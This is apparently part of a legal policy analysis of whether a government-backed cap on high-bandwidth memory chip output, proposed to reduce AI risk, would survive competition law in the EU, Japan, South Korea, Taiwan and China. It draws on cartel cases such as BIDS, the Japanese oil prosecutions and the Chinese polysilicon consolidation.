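Companies have a defence if national law requires their conduct or removes all possibility of competition, because Article 101 then does not apply. If some competition remains possible and the companies agree to suppress it, they are liable. The leading case began when the British bookmaker Ladbroke complained about off-course betting on French horse races, which the racing companies had entrusted to a single body. Cosmas (1997), an adviser to the European Court of Justice, considered in *Commission of the European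 Communities and French Republic v Ladbroke Racing Ltd* whether the Commission could reject the complaint without first examining whether French law was compatible with the treaty. The Court ruled later that year that the Commission only had to ask whether the law had left the companies free to act independently.

The European Court of Justice applied this test to production quotas in *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003). Italy had created a compulsory consortium of match manufacturers in 1923 and given it a monopoly on the Italian market. The finance ministry set the price of matches, and a committee divided production among the manufacturers. After a German match maker complained of difficulty selling in Italy, the Italian competition authority investigated. In 2000 it declared the Italian law contrary to EU rules and found that the manufacturers had broken those rules by sharing out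 production.

The Court distinguished between laws that require a restriction and laws that only make one easier.

| What national law does | Conduct before an authority sets the law aside | Conduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Requires the restriction | No penalty | Penalties possible once the decision is final |
| Encourages or facilitates it | Penalties possible, though the law is a mitigating factor | Penalties possible |

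When the law requires the restriction, the company is also protected against "other economic operators", so it should not have to pay damages to customers or a fine. American law has no protection as clear for a company that obeyed a foreign government.

The Italian manufacturers argued that quotas had made competition pointless, since none of them could gain by trying to sell more. The Court doubted this, because companies can compete in other ways even when prices are fixed, and the law had not specified how to divide production. Four of the committee's five members represented the manufacturers and could outvote the chairman, a state official. The Italian authority's investigation indicated that a different committee, made up entirely of the consortium's appointees, actually divided production. The manufacturers also swapped quotas in ways the law did not provide for. Their consortium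 agreed to buy matches from Swedish Match, a large foreign competitor, which promised in return not to enter the Italian market directly. The Court left the final decision to the Italian judges.

The HBM makers would face the same difficulty under design B, in which a government sets the total and the producers divide it. A law requiring them to divide 60 units might not excuse the division they chose, and it would not excuse a side deal to keep out a competitor.

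### When authorities must set the national law aside

EU countries must not undermine the competition rules that bind companies. Joliet, a judge at the European Court of Justice, traced this obligation to *INNO v ATAB*, a 1977 case about Belgian tobacco prices. A country may not require or encourage unlawful agreements, reinforce their effects, or hand its own regulatory decisions to private companies. If a national law does any of these things, the country's courts and public authorities must refuse to apply it.

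Design B's protection for chipmakers could therefore be temporary. Suppose Germany required three producers to agree on quotas. A competition authority could set that law aside, and the producers could be fined for continuing to follow it after the decision became final. They would need to stop cooperating by then.

Design C, in which officials set each quota, avoids this problem because there is no private agreement for the law to support. In *Meng* (1993), the Court upheld a German ban on insurance agents sharing their commission with customers because the government had not imposed it to reinforce an agreement among insurers. Officials may still take advice from the industry. In *Reiff* (1993), the Court accepted German road-haulage rates proposed by experts whom the industry had nominated, because the experts were not supposed to represent the industry and the minister could set different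 rates.

The European Community once ran a quota system of this kind for steel. In October 1980 the Commission declared a "manifest crisis" and began setting production quotas for individual steelmakers. The quotas lasted until 1988. The Commission's power to set them came from a coal and steel treaty that expired in 2002, so an EU cap on chips would need new legislation.

Companies subject to official quotas can still break competition law. The Community also limited sugar production in the 1970s, and the Commission fined sugar producers for dividing up national markets. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), the Court held that the quotas had left some competition for the producers to restrict, but it reduced the fines because so little remained.

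Most of the chips sold in Europe come from elsewhere, so producers would often be relying on a foreign government's order as their defence. The Commission considered this kind of defence when it fined airlines for coordinating cargo surcharges. Some airlines argued that authorities in Hong Kong and elsewhere had required them to coordinate. The Commission applied much the same test as it does for European laws and found that those authorities had not required it. A South Korean order that specified SK Hynix's exact quota would be a much better defence.

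### Irish beef and the limits of good intentions

In 1998 a study for Irish public bodies and the beef industry found that Ireland's plants could process far more cattle than farmers supplied, and recommended reducing the number of plants. Ten processors with about 93 per cent of the market between them later formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) and planned to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter. Some would close their plants and promise not to compete in Ireland for two years. Those that stayed open would compensate them by paying a levy on each animal slaughtered.

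The levy was €2 for each animal up to a processor's usual number and €11 for each one above it. A processor that normally handled 50,000 cattle would have paid €100,000, plus another €110,000 if it had taken 10,000 more from a competitor. The levy therefore discouraged the remaining processors from expanding, as well as funding the payments to those that left.

In *Competition Authority v BIDS* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that the plan restricted competition by object, so nobody had to prove that it would raise prices. Neither the processors' aim of rescuing an industry in crisis nor officials' support for the idea changed the result. *BIDS* is the European counterpart of *Socony-Vacuum* and the engineers' case, and design A, in which chipmakers agree on limits at a government's urging, would be just as clearly illegal under it.

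The companies have one more argument under European law, because Article 101(3) permits a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. BIDS invoked this exception when its case returned to Ireland, but dropped the argument in 2011.

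The exception has helped companies that agreed to stop making particular products. In 1999 the Commission allowed manufacturers with more than 90 per cent of European washing-machine sales to stop making the least efficient models. Buyers would pay more for a machine but recover the money through lower electricity bills, and the Commission estimated that the environmental benefits to society would be more than seven times the extra purchase cost. The manufacturers could still compete on price and sell as many efficient machines as they liked. HBM makers that agreed to limit their total output would give up the freedom to sell as much as they liked. Since the three supply practically the whole market, they would probably fail the condition that competition must survive.

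### Could a safety cap count as a sustainability agreement?

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability agreements. They define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and animal welfare as well as the climate, but do not mention dangerous AI. A chipmaker could argue that the definition also covers preventing a catastrophe. This argument would have a better chance in the EU than in the United States, where *Professional Engineers* prevents judges from weighing safety against competition.

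The guidelines recognise benefits to society as a whole if the buyers who pay more are among those who benefit and their share of the benefit makes up for the harm to them. An AI disaster could affect nearly everyone, so the buyers of AI chips would be among those the cap protected. It would be harder to show that their share of the benefit made up for the harm.

Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q and three producers cut their combined output from 60 units to 45. The price rises from 40 to 55, and buyers lose about 790 through higher prices and purchases they no longer make. If a disaster would cost those buyers 100,000, the cap would have to reduce its probability by about 0.8 percentage points to compensate them. The guidelines require benefits to be objective, concrete and verifiable. Nobody can currently measure the probability of an AI disaster to within one percentage point, let alone how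 much a 15-unit cut in memory output would change it.

The guidelines are more useful for a cap that governments have already agreed on. Under them, Article 101 does not cover agreements whose only purpose is to ensure compliance with sufficiently precise requirements in a binding international treaty, even if a country has not put those requirements into its own law. If a treaty gave Samsung a quota of 25 units, Samsung and its competitors could make a good case that an agreement to respect it falls outside Article 101. If the treaty specified only a total for South Korea, the producers would still have to choose their own shares, with no rule in the treaty for doing so. The guidelines do not bind courts, so a customer could ask a judge to take a stricter view.

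### Japan and its oil refiners

Japan's Antimonopoly Act forbids companies from restricting each other's output or prices if this substantially restrains competition "contrary to the public interest". Two prosecutions of the oil industry tested how the law applies when a ministry is involved.

In 1972 and 1973 the Petroleum Association of Japan told refiners how much crude oil each could process. The trade ministry, MITI, had a legal duty to plan the country's oil supply and had for years relied on the association to share out production. In September 1980 the Tokyo High Court held that the quotas had broken the Antimonopoly Act. But it acquitted the association and two of its officials because the ministry's behavior had given them good reason to believe they were acting lawfully.

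That acquittal would do little to protect chipmakers, because the court excused the defendants for an honest mistake about the law, and its judgment made it harder for later defendants to plead the same mistake.

The other prosecution concerned a series of price rises that twelve oil companies had agreed on during the same period and for which they had sought the ministry's approval. In February 1984 Japan's Supreme Court upheld most of the convictions. It accepted that a ministry may guide prices without specific statutory authority if circumstances require it, the method is reasonable, and the guidance does not conflict with the basic purpose of the Antimonopoly Act. Companies that cooperate with lawful guidance do not commit an offence. But the oil companies had made their own agreement, which the ministry's guidance did not require.

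Under this ruling, a chipmaker that decided alone to follow a ministry's request would have a good defence, but three chipmakers that met to decide how to respond would not. MITI gave such guidance when it pressed memory makers to follow its production forecasts under the 1986 chip agreement with the United States. The Japan Fair Trade Commission's 1994 guidelines say that official guidance does not excuse companies that violate the Act, and warn ministries that guidance on output or prices may lead companies to violate it.

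The Supreme Court also said that the public interest normally means free competition itself, but that an agreement might be lawful in exceptional cases where its benefits outweigh the harm to competition. In 1997, a Tokyo court considered a safety argument from an association of toy-gun makers that had asked shops to boycott a competitor whose guns exceeded the association's power limit. The court accepted that preventing injuries was a legitimate purpose and that the limit was reasonable. The association still lost, because its own members had been selling guns above the limit without being boycotted.

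The toy-gun case shows that Japanese courts will consider a safety argument and will look closely at whether the companies take the danger seriously themselves. But limiting a toy gun's power does not limit how many a company can sell, and no Japanese court appears to have accepted safety as a reason for competitors to restrict their total output.

Japan also allowed depression cartels from 1953 until parliament abolished them in 1999. The Japan Fair Trade Commission could approve temporary limits on output if prices had fallen below average production costs and many producers might otherwise have had to close. In the mid-1960s Japan had more than a thousand legal cartels of all kinds. Today's HBM makers could not plausibly have met the conditions for a depression cartel, because they are earning record profits. A cap in Japan would therefore need its own statute, under which officials set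 the quotas for plants such as Micron's in Hiroshima.

### South Korea's exemption for conduct under other laws

South Korea matters most for a cap on HBM because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's supply. Its Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act allows prison sentences and fines of up to 20 per cent of a cartel member's affected sales. Article 116 exempts "legitimate" conduct under another act or an order issued under that act.

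The South Korean Supreme Court reads this exemption narrowly. The other act must specifically permit an exception to free competition, for instance because the industry serves an important public interest, and the company may do only the minimum that the act requires. A general law requiring a ministry to promote safe AI would be too vague. An act authorising the ministry to limit each company's HBM production would fit the exemption well. A company that kept within its own limit would hardly need the exemption, though, because it would not have made an agreement with anyone.

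Companies can lose an antitrust exemption if they skip the steps it requires, even when a ministry supports them. South Korea's shipping law lets shipping companies agree on freight rates if they consult their customers and report the agreements to the shipping ministry. In 2022 the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined 23 shipping companies a total of 96.2 billion won for agreements on routes to South-East Asia that it said they had not properly reported. The shipping ministry supported the companies. A Seoul court ruled for one of them, Taiwan's Evergreen, holding that only the ministry could regulate such agreements. In 2025 the Supreme Court overturned that ruling and held that the commission could act.

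Informal government guidance, by contrast, may explain why companies behaved alike without an agreement. In 2010 the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined eleven makers of soju, a popular spirit, for raising prices together. Their executives had met regularly and discussed prices. But the National Tax Service effectively controlled the price of soju by supervising the market leader, Jinro, and smaller producers usually followed Jinro's price. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the evidence did not prove an agreement, since each producer might simply have been responding to the tax office and the market.

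Chipmakers should not count on a result this generous. The competition authority's guidelines protect companies that each follow official guidance separately, but not companies that use it as an opportunity to agree on details. If the industry ministry asked SK Hynix and Samsung to cut output by "around a fifth" and both cut by exactly 18 per cent in the same week, investigators would ask how they arrived at the same figure. Guidance that induced an agreement might reduce the fine but would not make the agreement lawful.

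### Taiwan's requirement of a statute

Taiwan's Fair Trade Act has a similar exemption in Article 46, but another law can take precedence over the act only if it does not conflict with the act's purposes, which include protecting consumers and ensuring fair competition. An official letter is not a law, so TSMC could not rely on one to excuse an agreement with a competitor. TSMC would face much less legal risk if the quota were set under an act of the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, especially if that act included an explanation of why safety justified higher prices.

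Taiwanese companies may also ask the Fair Trade Commission to approve some agreements in advance if they benefit the economy and the public interest. The permitted categories include joint limits on output during a downturn, when prices have fallen below average costs. Like Japan's exemption before 1999, this category would not cover AI chips during a boom.

Taiwan's competition authority has been strict about communication between competitors, though no Taiwanese ruling on official guidance is as well known as the soju case. In 2004 it fined Taiwan's two petrol suppliers, state-owned CPC and the private company Formosa Petrochemical, NT$6.5 million each. The companies had announced price changes in advance, which let each see whether the other would follow before the change took effect. The government's ownership of CPC did not protect either company from a fine. American judges have been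 more lenient about public statements in the DRAM supply cases, so a chipmaker that announced a planned output cut and waited for its competitors to respond might run a greater legal risk in Taiwan than in California.

### China's inquiry into memory makers

China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from restricting output and officials from abusing their power by forcing companies into unlawful agreements. Under rules issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the national competition authority, a company that proves it passively obeyed an administrative order may receive a lighter penalty but is not guaranteed immunity.

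An order with a proper basis in national law should be safer because the officials would not be abusing their power. China already has such a system for rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Ministries set annual quotas for mining and processing them and assign the quotas to named companies. A similar system could cover CXMT's memory production.

SAMR has investigated memory chips once before. In May 2018 its officials made unannounced visits to the Chinese offices of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron after phone and computer makers had complained about rising prices. That November a senior official said that investigators had made important progress and found a great deal of evidence. DRAM prices fell soon afterwards, and SAMR has published no finding or penalty. The case shows that China will investigate foreign producers whose chips it needs, but not what SAMR would treat as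 an agreement or accept as a defence.

### The polysilicon makers who cut capacity together

The best guide to how China would treat a producers' cap is the case of polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar panels. By 2025 Chinese factories could make far more of it than buyers wanted, and the largest producers were losing a lot of money. Officials condemned the price war as "involution", their term for competition that exhausts everyone and benefits no one. The China Securities Journal, 中国证券报 (2025), reported that in December 2025 the industry ministry promised to push outdated solar factories out of the market by "market-based" and lawful means.

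The producers themselves planned for six companies with more than three-quarters of China's polysilicon capacity to raise about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) to buy and idle roughly a third of the country's production, according to pv magazine's *China’s competition regulator halts $7 billion plan to consolidate polysilicon industry* (2026). They would use the profits from higher prices to repay the debts of the factories they bought. Caixin Global (2025) noted in July that the plan might violate antitrust law. The companies nevertheless set up a joint business in December to carry it out, but they had still not settled its production and sales quotas, according to an analyst in pv magazine's *China’s first polysilicon consolidation steps unlikely to move prices in Q1* (2025).

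On 6 January 2026 SAMR summoned the producers and their trade association to a closed meeting and halted the plan. It told them not to agree on capacity, output, sales volumes or prices, and not to exchange information on production and prices. It gave them until 20 January to explain in writing how they would correct their conduct. pv magazine learned of the meeting from people in the industry, and OPIS's *China Solar Faces Regulatory Reset With Halt to Coordinated Controls* quoted an industry source who thought SAMR was trying to dismantle arrangements that risked monopolising supply. Polysilicon futures fell by 9 per cent on 8 January and another 8 per cent the next day, which suggests that investors believed the reports.

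The producers could argue that they were doing what the government wanted, but SAMR did not accept this as an excuse. Still, it seems to have objected more to the companies' method than to the aim of closing factories. In April it joined other agencies in calling for controls on capacity, stricter standards and mergers. In September it unconditionally approved a purchase by Tongwei, the largest producer, of a smaller one, and said it supported mergers as a way out of involution, according to *市场监管总局无条件批准通威收购丽豪清能股权案，称支持企业摆脱低水平同质化内卷竞争* (2026) on the financial website JRJ (金融界). New energy limits should also force out inefficient factories. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) described standards on energy use and cost accounting as ways to speed up consolidation. The energy limits are the part of the episode closest to design C, because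 the government imposes them on each company.

SAMR also softened its tone on prices. At a meeting with solar companies in December 2025, it strictly forbade price collusion. At another in July 2026, it urged them to resist "vicious" low prices, and its announcement did not repeat the ban, as 金融界's *时隔半年多，市场监管总局再对光伏产业开展价格指导* (2026) pointed out.

A week later, eight polysilicon producers promised not to sell below a cost benchmark (Zhang, 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*). They also agreed to monitor one another and report violations to the authorities. The pledge carried no company seals, but the commentator 舒书 (2026, *光伏八巨头签署“不低于成本价”倡议*) warned that Chinese law can treat a shared understanding as an unlawful concerted practice even without a contract. The commentator thought a formal investigation unlikely and expected SAMR to steer the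 companies towards a looser arrangement.

The Securities Times (证券时报) article *新一轮硅料产能限制计划正在酝酿 供给端收缩力度或将加大* reported that the producers went further at a meeting in Hangzhou on 11 October, where they discussed limits on capacity, a minimum price of 43,000 yuan a tonne and a system for monitoring each other. If so, they were again discussing much of what SAMR had forbidden in January. For *硅料头部企业杭州开会划定价格底线*, 胥 (2026) asked two of the companies about the meeting. One confirmed the report, and the other said that the meeting had not covered prices. Neither article mentioned any action by SAMR.

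A Chinese chipmaker could not safely rely on SAMR's apparent tolerance in the autumn. SAMR had also let the polysilicon producers coordinate for about six months in 2025 before it stepped in, and it could change its emphasis again after doing so twice in a year. The producers would have been much safer if the industry ministry had set each company's output itself.

| Jurisdiction | Form of order that protects a producer | Remaining risk |
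|---|---|---|
| EU | A law under which officials set each quota and producers have no say in the shares | If producers divide the total, authorities must set the law aside and can punish later conduct |
| Japan | A statute that lets a ministry set each quota | Following informal guidance is safe only for companies that do not agree on their response |
| South Korea | An act, or an order under it, that specifically permits the limit | Courts read the exemption narrowly, and companies can lose it by skipping a required step |
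| Taiwan | A statute consistent with the aims of the Fair Trade Act | Official requests are largely untested, and public announcements can count as coordination |
| China | National rules that assign quotas to named companies | An improper order may only reduce the penalty, and enforcement can change within months |
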